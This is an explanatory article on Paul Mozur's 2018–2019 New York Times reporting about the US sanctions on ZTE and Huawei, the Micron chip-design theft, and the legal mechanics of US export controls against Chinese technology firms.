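# Paul Mozur's reporting on the ZTE and Huawei sanctions and the early US–China technology conflict, 2018–2019

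## Mozur's subject and the US–China technology dispute before April 2018

In 2018 and 2019 the United States government used its export rules against ZTE and Huawei, the two largest Chinese makers of telecom equipment. Both companies make smartphones as well as base stations and other gear for phone networks, and both relied on American chips. In April 2018 the Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying ZTE, which nearly put it out of business. In May 2019 the department placed Huawei on a trade blacklist. Paul Mozur of The New York Times reported on both episodes, often with colleagues. By the time of the ZTE ban, he had already been writing about the two companies' sanctions troubles for two years.

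Mozur covers technology and geopolitics in Asia, according to a biography at Lawfare. Mozur filed from Hong Kong in April 2017 and was working from Shanghai by May 2019, when PBS broadcast the interview *Paul Mozur on How China is Using Tech Against its Own People* (2019). According to a staff memo reprinted in *Mozur named global tech correspondent at NY Times* (Roush, 2023), Mozur spent eight years covering the business and politics of technology in Asia. Sanctions were only part of that work, and Mozur won the prizes listed in the memo for other reporting, such as coverage of the Myanmar military's use of Facebook and of surveillance in Xinjiang. China expelled Mozur and several other journalists in 2020. Mozur moved to Taiwan and became the *Times*'s global technology correspondent in 2023.

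### Denial orders and the Entity List

Export controls are government rules on which goods, software and technology companies may sell abroad, and to whom. In the United States, most commercial technology falls under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers. The regulations include a Commerce Control List of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The Congressional Research Service (2021) describes the regime as assuming clear distinctions between military and civilian users, an assumption that fits routers and processors poorly. The EAR also cover ordinary parts that are not on the Control List and usually ship without a licence. The rules still apply after export, so an American chip that a Chinese company sends on to Iran remains subject to them.

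One of Commerce's two main ways of cutting off a particular company is a denial order, a penalty for breaking the EAR. While it lasts, nobody may supply the company with anything the EAR cover. The law firm Wiley Rein stressed to its clients in *Commerce Suspends Export Privileges of Chinese Telecom Giant ZTE* (2018) that the order against ZTE covered even common off-the-shelf components and commercial software. A company under such an order may not buy, use, store or finance items covered by the EAR, or apply for a licence to get them. Foreign firms that resell American goods must also stop supplying it.

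The Entity List names organisations that may receive items covered by the EAR only under a licence, and a company can be listed without having broken any rule. Under the regulations of the Bureau of Industry and Security, the test is a reasonable belief that the organisation is acting against American national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. A committee with members from Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and sometimes Treasury, generally decides. The bureau began the list in 1997 to keep goods away from programmes for weapons of mass destruction and later widened the grounds. According to the bureau's *Entity List FAQs* (2016), since updated, officials most commonly review licence applications with a presumption of denial, so a listing can come close to a ban. But officials can still allow particular sales. They can also allow all sales for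 a few months, as they did for ZTE.

### How ZTE came to be on probation

In a May 2018 article for Good Authority, Graham Webster, a researcher on US–China technology policy then at Yale Law School, distinguished two disputes between ZTE and the US government. The older one was about spying. In 2012 the House Intelligence Committee concluded that ZTE and Huawei could not be trusted to be free of foreign state influence, and advised American networks to avoid their equipment. Webster pointed out that officials who gave such warnings described what might be possible and cited no specific cases. The other dispute was about sanctions, and in that one the government had documentary evidence.

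Most of the details of ZTE's dealings with Iran became public on 7 March 2017, in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Secretary of Commerce Wilbur L. Ross, Jr. Announces $1.19 Billion Penalty* (2017) and a companion release from the Justice Department. In December 2010 ZTE had signed contracts to build phone networks in Iran. Each was worth hundreds of millions of dollars and required American components that the U.S. embargo barred from the country. ZTE planned to have what its managers called an "isolation company" buy and ship the components. Instead, ZTE shipped them itself, packed among its own products. It left them off the customs declarations but included them on the packing lists inside the containers. In September 2011 four senior managers signed a memo proposing more isolation companies.

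ZTE paused its trade with Iran after Reuters reported on it in March 2012, but resumed while federal investigators were still at work and continued until January 2016. Over six years it sent about $32 million of American items to Iran without licences, and Commerce counted another 283 shipments to North Korea. ZTE told its lawyers that the Iranian business had stopped, and the lawyers, who believed it, told the Justice Department the same. A team of about 13 employees deleted records of the later deals from the company's databases before forensic accountants could see them. Each had signed a secrecy agreement with a penalty of one million renminbi, roughly $150,000.

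Commerce had put ZTE on the Entity List in March 2016, a year before the settlement, and had taken the unusual step of publishing two internal ZTE documents as its grounds. Mozur reported in *U.S. Restricts Sales to ZTE, Saying It Breached Sanctions* (2016) that ZTE executives had written in one of them that the company had projects in all five major embargoed countries, and had called Iran the "biggest risk". The other document laid out the scheme for shell companies. The listing required American suppliers to get a licence to sell to ZTE, but Commerce immediately began granting relief. Fortune (2017) described a temporary general licence that the department had extended several times, most recently to 29 March 2017. The New York Times' *U.S. Fines ZTE of China $1.19 Billion for Breaching Sanctions* (2017) said the ban "was never put in place". That fairly describes the effect, since ZTE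 went on buying, although the listing was still legally in force.

The settlement totaled $1.19 billion: $661 million to Commerce, $430 million in criminal fines and forfeiture, and $101 million to the Treasury. Commerce suspended $300 million of its share, so ZTE had to pay about $892 million unless it offended again. The Times mistakenly called the full $1.19 billion, which included civil penalties, the largest criminal fine in an American sanctions case. The criminal fine was $287 million, a record for prosecutions under the emergency powers law that the Justice Department used.

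ZTE's deal included a seven-year denial order, which mattered more for later events than the money. Commerce suspended the order on condition of good behaviour and could activate it quickly "if any aspect of this deal is not met". The condition covered honesty with officials as well as exports, so a false statement could bring the same penalty as a new shipment to Iran. In October 2017 the Bureau of Industry and Security was still presenting the case as a lesson for other companies. Its slides, quoted by Webster, included "Don't lie" and "Don't restart your criminal activity during the investigation." Six months later the bureau activated the order, saying ZTE had lied about disciplining its staff.

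### The trail from ZTE to Huawei

The second of the two ZTE documents also described a larger rival, code-named F7, as a model for doing business in embargoed countries and at times as a warning. In March 2016 the Times reported that the description fitted Huawei. F7 had tried to buy an American company called 3Leaf in 2010 and had met official opposition; Huawei had agreed to buy 3Leaf's main assets that same year and dropped the bid in February 2011. F7 also had a joint venture with the security company Symantec, as did Huawei. Morris (2016) credited the Times with the find in *Documents Implicate China's Huawei in Concealing Sanctioned Trade*, a piece for Fortune. It is less certain whether Mozur wrote the Times report, because a bilingual reprint on the Chinese site Kekenet (2016) has no byline.

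The match is persuasive evidence of who F7 was, but much weaker evidence of what F7 did. The Times acknowledged at the time that the account came from a competitor, that ZTE's legal department had gathered some of it, and that outsiders could not tell how accurate it was. Huawei declined to comment.

In April 2017, under a sole byline, Mozur wrote in *Huawei, Chinese Technology Giant, Is Focus of Widening U.S. Investigation* (2017) that the Treasury had sent Huawei's Texas offices a previously unreported subpoena the December before. Officials wanted a description of the technology and services Huawei had provided to Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria over five years, with the names of those involved. The Commerce Department had sent its own subpoena in the summer of 2016, which also covered North Korea. Mozur noted that an administrative subpoena did not mean a criminal investigation. If officials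 found that Huawei had broken American law, he wrote, it could lose access to American components. Because Huawei was one of the two largest makers of cellular equipment, that loss could affect the building of mobile networks around the world.

### The March 2018 article

By early 2018 the dispute had spread from individual companies to industrial policy. Made in China 2025 is Beijing's 2015 plan to replace foreign suppliers in advanced industries, including chips. Adam Segal, a technology and security specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, writes in *Seizing Core Technologies* that Washington aimed a 25 per cent tariff at 1,300 industrial, transport and medical products that benefited from the plan. In March 2018 the Trump administration accused Beijing of stealing American know-how and proposed tariffs on $60 billion of Chinese goods. China responded with tariffs on $3 billion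 of American goods.

Within days the Times published "For the U.S. and China, a Technology Cold War That's Freezing Over". Raymond Zhong and Mozur are believed to have written it, but the syndicated text in the Deccan Herald had no byline, so this credit is less certain than the one for the April 2017 report. The reporters described two countries that had been putting up barriers for years. Beijing blocked Facebook and Twitter and made Apple store Chinese customers' data in China. American regulators stopped Chinese purchases of American technology companies and kept Huawei largely out of the American market.

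The Times gave Edward Snowden's leaks a large part in its account of the Chinese side of the dispute. In 2013 Snowden, a former American intelligence contractor, released documents showing ties between American technology providers and the National Security Agency's surveillance programme. Rogier Creemers, a scholar of Chinese technology policy at Leiden University, told the Times that China concluded it relied too much on American technology it could not control. A magazine linked to the Communist Party named eight American companies that had penetrated furthest into China's information systems and called them the "Eight Guardian Warriors": Apple, Cisco, Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, Oracle and Qualcomm.

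Chinese authorities then put pressure on American technology companies. Beijing banned the newest version of Windows from government offices, and antitrust investigators raided Microsoft. Officials dropped Cisco, Apple and Intel products from state purchasing guides, and Qualcomm paid a $975 million fine. To protect their sales, American companies formed joint ventures with Chinese partners. By 2018, the Trump administration was denouncing this kind of venture as unfair.

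This account probably gives Snowden too much weight as a starting point, since the leaks seem to have strengthened an existing suspicion. In written testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Webster noted that before the leaks, Chinese commentators had already picked out the same eight companies and people were discussing a campaign of "de-Ciscoization".

The main American example was Qualcomm, the San Diego chip designer. Trump had just blocked a hostile bid for it by Broadcom, which had its headquarters in Singapore. The administration worried that a weakened Qualcomm would give Huawei more influence over 5G, the next generation of mobile networks. Lawfare adds that the government committee that screens foreign investment had taken the rare step of reviewing the bid pre-emptively, and had ordered Qualcomm to delay a shareholder meeting during the review. The case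 shows how broad the idea of a security threat had become by then, since the bidder was not Chinese and the feared harm was a loss of commercial strength.

The reporters wrote in the article that China's semiconductor effort was still in its early days, but that most observers thought it "only a matter of time" before Chinese factories caught up with those in the United States, South Korea and Taiwan. They named none of these observers and gave no date, which makes the forecast hard to prove wrong. The obstacle they discussed was the failure of Chinese attempts to buy foreign chip makers, such as the state-owned Tsinghua Unigroup's $23 billion bid for the memory maker Micron in 2015.

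The reporters also considered who could hurt whom, and focused on what Beijing could do to American companies. It could hold up Qualcomm's $44 billion purchase of the Dutch chip maker NXP, impose costly tests on new products, or make business harder for Apple, which had earned nearly $18 billion in China in a single quarter. They thought Washington might back down first in an all-out trade war. They did not raise the possibility that Washington would cut off a Chinese company's supply of chips, although Mozur had described that danger for Huawei a year earlier and the suspended order against ZTE was already in place.

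### The quarrel over "cold war"

The headline drew objections almost at once. On CGTN, the Chinese state broadcaster, a guest said there were "some skirmishes" between the two countries but no cold war. In December 2018 Webster, by then at the think tank New America, made a fuller case in an essay for MIT Technology Review, *The US and China aren't in a "cold war"*. Webster quoted the opening line of the March article along with two similar phrases from the Times. Webster argued that American and Soviet science had developed largely separately, whereas American and Chinese companies belong to one system. ZTE nearly closed because it couldn't get American chips, and Apple would be in serious trouble without Chinese factories and customers. Webster also thought the phrase was harmful because it leads policymakers back to the strategies of another era and makes people in each country more hostile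 to the other.

The Times reporters already agreed on the first point. They had quoted Segal saying that the two countries had "so intertwined their science and technology systems" while still regarding each other as adversaries, and that this had not happened before. They had also contrasted China with Japan, a technological rival but a military ally, and with the Soviet Union, a rival in defence but a laggard in commerce. So the disagreement is mostly about the label. Webster's worry about the label's effects may well be right, but the essay gives no example of a policy that the label made worse.

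Conflict between interdependent countries can still be severe. Losing American chips could ruin ZTE, which relied on them, but not a Soviet manufacturer that used none. In *Symbiosis and Strife*, Richard Danzig and Lorand Laskai write that the US and Chinese governments have both come to see their mutual dependence as a weakness and are competing to control the technologies that connect them. They also think the lessons of the Cold War apply poorly, partly because Washington has no aim towards China clear enough to make a broad separation desirable.

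The comparison may be more useful for export controls than Webster allowed. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) studies CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc. The study finds that the controls kept expanding, which weakened enforcement and encouraged countries to defect, and that the Soviet Union obtained key technologies anyway. It judges the present controls on China to be similarly porous.

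## The ZTE ban and Chinese alarm over American chips, 2018

The United States cut ZTE off from American exports in April 2018 because the company had lied about disciplining its staff. Richard Majauskas of the Commerce Department signed the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation*, which relied on two letters from ZTE's lawyers. They sent the first in November 2016, during the government's investigation, and the second in July 2017, when ZTE was on probation. Across the two letters, ZTE said it had punished or would punish 39 people for their part in the illegal sales. The second letter said ZTE had already disciplined nine named employees, including three from the team that had deleted the Iran records.

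On 2 February 2018 the bureau asked for a status report on everyone named, including their pay and bonuses. On a 6 March call, ZTE's lawyers admitted that the letters contained false statements. The company had not sent the promised letters of reprimand, and it had paid 2016 bonuses to all but one of the people concerned, after promising to cut some of those bonuses by 30 to 50 per cent. Stecklow, Freifeld and Jiang (2018) reported in *U.S. ban on sales to China's ZTE opens fresh front* (Reuters) that ZTE had dismissed four senior employees as agreed but had not disciplined the other 35.

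The ZTE denial order supports the charge that ZTE paid annual bonuses it had promised to reduce, but nothing in it suggests that anyone got extra money for breaking the law. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross put the charge more strongly in the U.S. Commerce Department's *Secretary Ross Announces Activation of ZTE Denial Order* (2018), saying that ZTE had "rewarded" its staff instead of reprimanding them.

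ZTE asked for time to investigate, and asked why it would risk a ban that would "effectively destroy the Company" to avoid sending some letters and docking some bonuses. Majauskas replied that ZTE had taken worse risks before, when it lied to investigators and destroyed evidence, and that the statements were false whatever its motives. The bureau could have collected the suspended $300 million fine without imposing the ban, but Majauskas thought that would be pointless because the $892 million ZTE had already paid had not made it honest. The order was dated 15 April and was to last until March 2025. Commerce announced it on 16 April.

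Because the ban came during a tariff dispute, many people thought it was part of that dispute. The Commerce Department denied any connection, and the dates mostly support the denial, since the bureau had asked its question about bonuses weeks before the administration proposed its March tariffs. Cignal AI, a firm that researches the optical-network industry, called the trade explanation "lazy thinking". But the president soon made the ban part of the trade talks.

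### Why ZTE could not work around the ban

Estimates of ZTE's reliance on American parts varied by a factor of two. Stecklow and colleagues reported that American companies supplied an estimated 25 to 30 per cent of the components in its equipment. An analyst at the bank Nomura put American parts at no more than 15 per cent of ZTE's total bill of materials, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's 5G expansion plans threatened as ZTE is pinched*, though the two figures may not measure the same thing. A ZTE official said the company paid $2.3 billion to 211 American exporters in 2017, according to Pakistan Today's *ZTE paid $2.3 billion to US exporters in 2017* (2018). Qualcomm, Broadcom, Intel and Texas Instruments received more than $100 million each. ZTE's revenue that year was about $17 billion, so its American purchases equalled nearly 14 per cent of revenue, and presumably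 a larger share of its spending on parts.

Even the lowest of these figures was enough to stop production, because a phone can't work without a processor, even if its other parts are Chinese. Semiconductor Today (2018) reported that about half of ZTE's phones were thought to run on Qualcomm processors. The South China Morning Post cited a report by the brokerage Citic Securities that ZTE also got its baseband and radio chips, storage and most of its optical components from the United States.

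Cignal AI saw no way around the ban for ZTE's network equipment. Some optical parts, such as tunable lasers and the switches that route different wavelengths of light through a fibre network, had no source outside the United States. Japanese companies made some of the others, but Cignal AI's contacts there did not plan to supply ZTE either. The order also restricted servicing of ZTE's equipment. Its ban on software threatened the phone business, because an Android phone was almost impossible to sell outside China without Google's app store, one analyst told Reuters.

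ZTE had built up a stockpile after the 2016 listing, but according to Cignal AI it stopped adding to it once the settlement seemed to have closed the matter. The stock lasted about a month. On 9 May ZTE announced in a filing, quoted in Reuters' *China's ZTE Corp says main business operations cease due to US ban*, that its "major operating activities" had ceased. The Los Angeles Times (2018) reported that all three of its main divisions had almost stopped selling, and that the Australian carrier Telstra had dropped its phones. According to people who spoke to TechCentral, most of the 75,000 employees were idle while the company spent an estimated 80 to 100 million yuan a day on running costs.

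### The rescue

On Sunday 13 May President Trump tweeted that he was working with Xi Jinping to get ZTE back into business. "Too many jobs in China lost," he wrote, adding that he had instructed the Commerce Department "to get it done". A White House spokeswoman then said that Ross would exercise "independent judgment", which was hard to reconcile with the tweet. Trump later said he was reconsidering the ban as a favour to Xi.

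Commerce announced a new settlement on 7 June. ZTE had to pay $1 billion and place another $400 million in escrow, which the government could take if ZTE broke the terms. It also had to replace its whole board and senior leadership and accept a team of compliance coordinators, chosen by the bureau, for ten years. A new ten-year suspended denial order replaced the old one. Ross put the total penalty at $2.29 billion in a statement that AJOT reprinted as *ZTE Board, Management Changes and Strictest BIS Compliance Requirements Ever*. That total included the $892 million from 2017 and the escrow money.

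Members of both parties tried to undo the deal, as Wiley Rein described in *ZTE Export Privileges to Be Reinstated Under Terms of New Settlement Agreement* (2018). Senators Tom Cotton, Chris Van Hollen and Chuck Schumer proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill that would have restored the penalties, but Congress left it out of the final act. Majauskas ended the ban on 13 July with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Terminating Denial Order Issued on April 15, 2018* (2018).

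The ban had lasted 88 days. Cignal AI had expected it to last much longer because it read the order as a sign that the Commerce Department was unwilling to negotiate. By late August, ZTE's new chairman was telling shareholders that production was back to normal. Barrett (2018), in *Embattled ZTE Is Back on Track, But Its Core Problem Remains*, pointed out that ZTE still depended on the same suppliers and that Washington could halt its production again.

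### Mozur and Zhong on the rescue

Mozur and Raymond Zhong's article *In About-Face on Trade, Trump Vows to Protect ZTE Jobs in China* (2018) covered the tweet within a day. The reprint in the Chattanooga Times Free Press has no byline, but Snell's *ZTE*, a post on the technology site Six Colors, quotes the article and credits both reporters. The article's summary of the case against ZTE agrees with the order, including on ZTE's request for more time.

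They argued first that the rescue relieved pressure at a useful moment but did not make either country trust the other with sensitive technology. Trump was due to meet Kim Jong Un in June and needed China's help, and Xi's adviser Liu He was about to visit Washington for trade talks. But China would not give up Made in China 2025, and American trust in Chinese companies was unlikely to grow, so a lasting deal might be hard to reach. They called the conflict a "deepening technological cold war", the label that Webster later attacked.

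The relief was brief. The trade talks had already stalled when Commerce lifted the ban in July, according to the Los Angeles Times, and by November American tariffs covered $250 billion of Chinese goods. Scott Kennedy, a China specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, had been more doubtful than the reporters from the start. He told NPR's Anthony Kuhn, in *Why The ZTE Case Is Causing Some In China To Think*, that a trade war still looked likely.

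Mozur and Zhong also warned that a pardon would set a difficult precedent. If a president could rescue a company for diplomatic reasons, Commerce would have less authority to enforce its rules, and the controls might work less well against other companies. The evidence for this is mixed. The rescue showed Beijing that it could negotiate an export penalty with the president, and ending the ban became a key Chinese demand. But ZTE lost its leadership and paid more than it had in 2017, and other companies could now see how quickly a ban could shut them down. Commerce also kept using its powers, adding another Chinese company, the memory maker Fujian Jinhua, to the Entity List in October.

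The article's last argument concerned Huawei, which was under investigation for breaking the same sanctions. Because Huawei was much larger and more important to China's industrial plans, the reporters thought it "could be a much more significant chip in trade negotiations". They also wrote that Washington could cripple a Chinese company simply by withholding components. This was the main omission from the March article, which had dwelt on China's ways of hurting American companies. They did not say how much of ZTE's equipment was American or why it couldn't buy substitutes, so readers could not judge how dependent it was on American suppliers.

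### Alarm in China

Chinese commentators online described the ban as a single sword stroke to the throat, according to the Internet Governance Project's *A Chinese Perspective on the Growing High-Tech Cold War*. At a national cybersecurity conference on 20 April, four days after the ban was announced, Xi urged Chinese companies to develop their own semiconductors. Later that month he visited two chip makers in Wuhan, where he said that "independent core technology determines the survival of businesses", Zhao and Stanton (2018) reported in *SinoTech*. In late May he told the country's leading scientists that China could not expect to get core technology by asking, buying or begging, according to the translation in CCAS's *China-Leadership; Xi Jinping on Science and Technology*.

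China's push for "core technology" predated the ban. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Puts ‘Indigenous Innovation’ and ‘Core Technologies’ at the Center* lists earlier speeches, including one from April 2016 in which Xi used the term repeatedly. The ban provided a vivid example of why China needed such technology, and the state press used it at once. An expert in China Daily cited ZTE as the reason China had to develop core technologies and so "chart its own destiny".

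The best-known account of the alarm is *Near-Collapse of ZTE May Be China’s Sputnik Moment*, which Li Yuan, not Mozur, wrote for The New York Times in June. Syndicated copies have no byline, but the writer says she is beginning a new column, and Li's column on Chinese technology, The New New World, began that month. Li compared the ban with the Soviet satellite launch of 1957, which showed Americans that they had fallen behind. Pony Ma, the chief executive of the internet company Tencent, had said at a science forum in May that however advanced China's mobile payments were, "without microchips and operating systems, we can't compete competently". Dong Jielin, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Li that Chinese prosperity "was built on sand".

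Li was equally interested in why people had been surprised. China still imported 90 per cent of its semiconductor components, although the industry had been a national priority since 2000. Propaganda had drowned out sceptics, and American investors such as Michael Moritz and Peter Thiel had also been impressed by China's rise. Venture capitalists had funded start-ups that could go public quickly. Even after the ban, some articles critical of the chip industry vanished from the Chinese internet.

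The comparison with Sputnik describes the shock better than its cause. In 1957 a rival had done something the United States could not yet do, whereas in 2018 Washington had withheld parts that Chinese companies had been buying for years. Cignal AI argued in April that the ban would not speed up Chinese efforts to make components, because Huawei and others were already hard at work on them. Li's evidence suggests that the ban did at least attract more money. Albert Liu, who ran the chip start-up Kneron, said that one in four investors used to show interest, but that nine in ten did after the ban, over about 50 meetings in May. The appliance maker Gree promised to spend $7.8 billion on chips over three years.

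China could not close the gap quickly with money. Caixin Global's *The Wake-Up Call for China’s Chip Industry* quoted an estimate that imports made up as much as 95 per cent of some high-end categories, including processors and chip-design software. Manufacturing was the weakest point. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, had only just mastered the 28-nanometre process, while TSMC, Samsung and Intel were working on 7 nanometres, a much finer and more efficient process. Caixin put SMIC five to ten years behind. Some in the industry concluded that the state should do more. Wei Shaojun, director of Tsinghua University's microelectronics institute, said that leaving the market to allocate resources was "actually not feasible".

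In Kennedy's view, the downside of the ban was that Washington, by hitting ZTE so hard, had told China that "techno-nationalism is the right way to go". He may be right, but the ban punished ZTE for specific lies, and a lighter penalty would have damaged Washington's credibility.

### The theft of Micron's designs

On 22 June Mozur published "Inside a Heist of American Chip Designs, as China Bids for Tech Power", an investigation into how engineers in Taiwan had taken designs for DRAM chips, the most common kind of computer memory, from Micron, the American company that Tsinghua Unigroup had tried to buy in 2015. According to Fortune's *Spy games continued* (2018), the engineers worked for UMC, a Taiwanese chip maker, and meant the designs for a new $5.7 billion factory in mainland China. The factory belonged to Fujian Jinhua, a state-owned company.

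Stephen Chen, who had run Micron's Taiwanese subsidiary, was the link between the companies. He resigned in July 2015 and joined UMC in September. According to court papers collected by the National Security Archive, he then helped negotiate an agreement for UMC to develop DRAM technology with Jinhua. The later American indictment alleged that Chen hired two engineers from the subsidiary, J.T. Ho and Kenny Wang, who brought Micron's secrets with them. Caixin Global's *U.S.-China Microchip Feud Moves Into Federal Court* (2018) reports that prosecutors accused Wang of downloading more than 900 confidential files.

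The people involved hid their work badly. Managers from UMC and Jinhua used Micron's internal code names, which outsiders would not normally know, while recruiting in Silicon Valley in October 2016. When the Taiwanese authorities raided UMC in February 2017, employees put the incriminating devices in a locker, where investigators found them. Marketplace's *Amateur mistakes sink thieves of U.S. technology working for China* (2020) describes both episodes.

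Micron sued UMC and Jinhua in December 2017. They responded in 2018 with a patent suit in China, and a court there temporarily blocked some of Micron's products. The Register (2018) exaggerated in reporting that China had banned Micron's exports; the affected products made up only about 1 per cent of the company's revenue. Chinese antitrust officials also began investigating Micron for price fixing. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Egregious Cases of Chinese Theft of American Intellectual Property* (2020), which cites Mozur's article as its source, treats the patent suit and the investigation as parts of a single government campaign to force companies to hand over technology or drop complaints of theft. The timing suggests coordination, but a local lawsuit and an antitrust inquiry do not by themselves prove that the central government directed them.

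A US federal grand jury indicted UMC, Jinhua, Chen, Ho and Wang under seal on 27 September 2018. At the end of October the Commerce Department put Jinhua on the Entity List, arguing that its new factory threatened the survival of American companies that supplied memory chips for military systems. On 1 November the Justice Department announced the charges and valued the stolen secrets at nearly $9 billion (Fleishman, 2018, *Justice Department Charges Chinese-Controlled Firm With Semiconductor Trade Secret Theft*). It also filed a civil suit to keep the two companies' DRAM out of the United States.

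The charges were weaker confirmation of Mozur's article than they seemed. In a statement published by Evertiq, UMC complained that they were "virtually the same" as the allegations in Micron's own lawsuit, which Mozur had also drawn on. The outcome in court is better evidence. In October 2020 UMC pleaded guilty to trade secret theft, paid a $60 million fine and agreed to help prosecute Jinhua, and prosecutors dropped the more serious charges against it, including conspiracy to commit economic espionage. Micron settled with UMC in 2021 and with Jinhua in December 2023.

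Judge Maxine Chesney tried Jinhua's criminal case without a jury in San Francisco and acquitted the company in February 2024, finding that prosecutors had not proved that it misappropriated Micron's secrets. It was the only American criminal trial to examine whether Jinhua knowingly took part in the theft at UMC. The theft itself, the core of Mozur's story, is well established. The Entity listing had already cut Jinhua off from the American machines it needed to make chips, within months of the company building its factory and more than five years before the verdict.

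## The measures against Huawei and Chinese AI companies, 2019

Huawei was a much bigger target than ZTE or Jinhua. It was the world's largest maker of telecom equipment and China's biggest phone maker, and it spent $11 billion on American components in 2018, nearly five times what ZTE had spent the year before. About a quarter of its suppliers were American, according to *Trump Administration Moves to Cut Off Huawei from U.S. Components and Networks* (Brown and Lim, 2019).

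On 15 May 2019, five days after raising tariffs on $200 billion of Chinese goods, the Trump administration took two steps against Huawei. President Trump signed an order that could stop Americans from buying the company's equipment, though it had no immediate effect. The Commerce Department announced that it was putting Huawei on the Entity List, which immediately barred anyone from supplying it with items covered by the EAR without a licence.

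### The order and the listing

The executive order declared a national emergency over threats to communications technology. It allowed the Secretary of Commerce to block a purchase if the supplier was under the control or jurisdiction of a "foreign adversary" and the deal posed an undue risk of sabotage, a risk of catastrophic damage to critical infrastructure, or some other unacceptable risk to national security. The order named neither Huawei nor China, and it gave Commerce 150 days to write the rules for implementing it. The department did not issue those rules until January 2021, according to *Huawei and U.S. Law*, a Congressional Research Service study (Mulligan and Linebaugh, 2021). The rules named China as an adversary.

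The listing took effect on 16 May and covered Huawei and 68 of its affiliates in 26 places, from Bolivia to Vietnam, including HiSilicon, which designs Huawei's chips. Officials would review licence applications with a presumption of denial. The bureau argued that the affiliates had to be listed too because Huawei would otherwise use them to get around the restrictions.

The United States acted against Huawei mainly over Iran, as it had against ZTE. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) cited a 13-count federal indictment in New York, which accused Huawei of causing American banking services to reach Iran without a Treasury licence and of obstructing the investigation. Mozur had reported in 2017 that Huawei could lose access to American components if it was found to have broken the law, but the Bureau restricted its access on the basis of an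 accusation.

In public, though, officials talked mostly about spying. Vice President Mike Pence said Chinese law gave Beijing access to the data that companies like Huawei collected. Huawei denied building backdoors into its equipment for the Chinese government, and outside analysts disagreed about how secure its products were. It mattered whether sanctions or spying was the real complaint, because Huawei might have settled a sanctions case by paying and reforming, as ZTE did, but it could hardly settle a complaint about China's legal system. Congress made a quick settlement harder still. The defence act for 2020 barred Commerce from taking Huawei off the list until the company had resolved the charges and the department had certified that it had reduced the other security threats as far as possible.

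### The temporary licence and Google

On 20 May Commerce issued a 90-day general licence. Wilbur Ross said in a statement from the U.S. Department of Commerce (2019) that it gave operators "time to make other arrangements". Epstein, Elling and Kim (2019), in *The Drama Around Huawei*, list the four activities that it allowed:

- maintaining existing networks, under contracts signed by 16 May;
- supporting Huawei phones that were already on the market;
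- telling Huawei about security flaws in its products;
- working with Huawei on 5G standards in recognised international bodies.

The licence was much narrower than ZTE's 2016 licence, which let ZTE keep buying as before. It was meant for Huawei's customers, including small rural American carriers that had built their networks with Huawei's cheap equipment. It did not let Huawei buy American parts for new products. Commerce extended the licence several times and let it lapse in August 2020.

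Google, Intel and Qualcomm cut off supplies within days. The loss of Google seems to have hurt most. On new models, Huawei lost Google's app store, maps and other services. Beijing already blocked those services in China, so the damage was to Huawei's sales abroad. Huawei could still use the core of Android, which is open-source, so Bajak (2019) slightly overstated the loss in *Trump Administration Gives Smaller Wireless Companies More Time to Cut Off Huawei* by writing that Huawei could no longer use Android in its phones.

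### The article of 25 June

The chip makers soon resumed sales to Huawei. On 25 June the *Times* published "U.S. Tech Companies Sidestep a Trump Ban, to Keep Selling to Huawei", which Mozur and Cecilia Kang, a technology reporter in Washington, probably wrote. Four people with knowledge of the sales told the *Times* that American companies, including Intel and Micron, were still selling Huawei millions of dollars of products. The goods came from outside the United States and had begun to reach Huawei about three weeks earlier. TechNode's summary of the article, *U.S. Tech Companies Sidestep a Trump Ban, to Keep Selling to Huawei* (2019), adds that many executives knew little about export controls and had at first stopped shipping because they were confused.

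Micron confirmed the same day that it had resumed some shipments after its lawyers studied the restrictions, according to an agency report in TechCentral, *US companies find legal ways around Huawei blacklist* (2019). The evidence about Intel was weaker, because the agency relied on one unnamed person, who may have been one of the *Times*'s four sources. An Intel executive had also told Zhang and Tan (2019), in *Intel Huddles With White House to Continue Supplying Huawei*, that the company was in talks with American officials about supplying Huawei. Caixin published that article on 11 June, when, according to the *Times*, companies were already shipping components. Both accounts could be true if Intel was selling some products and asking officials about others.

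The article could not establish how much of the trade had survived. Nobody knew what share of the components was for future Huawei products, and "millions of dollars" is small compared with $11 billion a year. Later evidence suggests that the ban left a large gap. In August Paul Triolo, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told Bajak that most of the continuing shipments of American semiconductors to China fell outside the restrictions. Some suppliers still lost a lot of business. Broadcom, for example, expected the ban to cost it $2 billion.

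Officials disagreed about whether to object to the sales. According to the passage quoted in Tech.co's *US Tech Giants Are Reportedly Selling to Huawei Despite Ban*, some thought the sales weakened the pressure on Huawei and violated "the spirit of the law", a phrase that suggests the letter of the law allowed them. Others welcomed the sales because they reduced the harm to American companies.

### Why the sales were legal

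The Entity List restricts only items that the EAR cover, which include American-made goods and some products made abroad. Under the de minimis rule, a foreign-made product going to China is generally outside the EAR if controlled American content makes up 25 per cent of its value or less.

Suppose a company makes a $20 chip in Malaysia. If the chip contains $4 of controlled American content (20 per cent), the company can sell it to Huawei without a licence. If it contains $6 (30 per cent), the company needs a licence, which officials will probably refuse.

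American content counts as "controlled" only if it would need a licence to go to the country in question, and most ordinary commercial parts need none for China. The National Law Review explained that such parts were not counted even when the buyer was Huawei, although Huawei could not have bought the same parts directly. The imaginary chip could therefore contain $4 of controlled content and $10 of ordinary American content and still be outside the EAR.

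A company also had to consider the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export controls to some goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. In 2019 the rule applied to sales to China only when both the American technology and the resulting product were controlled for national security reasons, which excluded many commercial chips.

On 29 May, the law firm Akin Gump sent out an alert about these rules, *Reminder* (2019), which warned foreign companies that they were not exempt. Its first contact was Kevin Wolf, a former assistant secretary of commerce who had overseen export controls. The alert explained that the prohibitions are "blind to the nationality of the exporter", so a European company would need a licence to send Huawei an American-made toothbrush. The same principle worked in favour of American companies, because it meant Micron could sell Huawei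 a foreign-made chip on the same terms as a Korean competitor.

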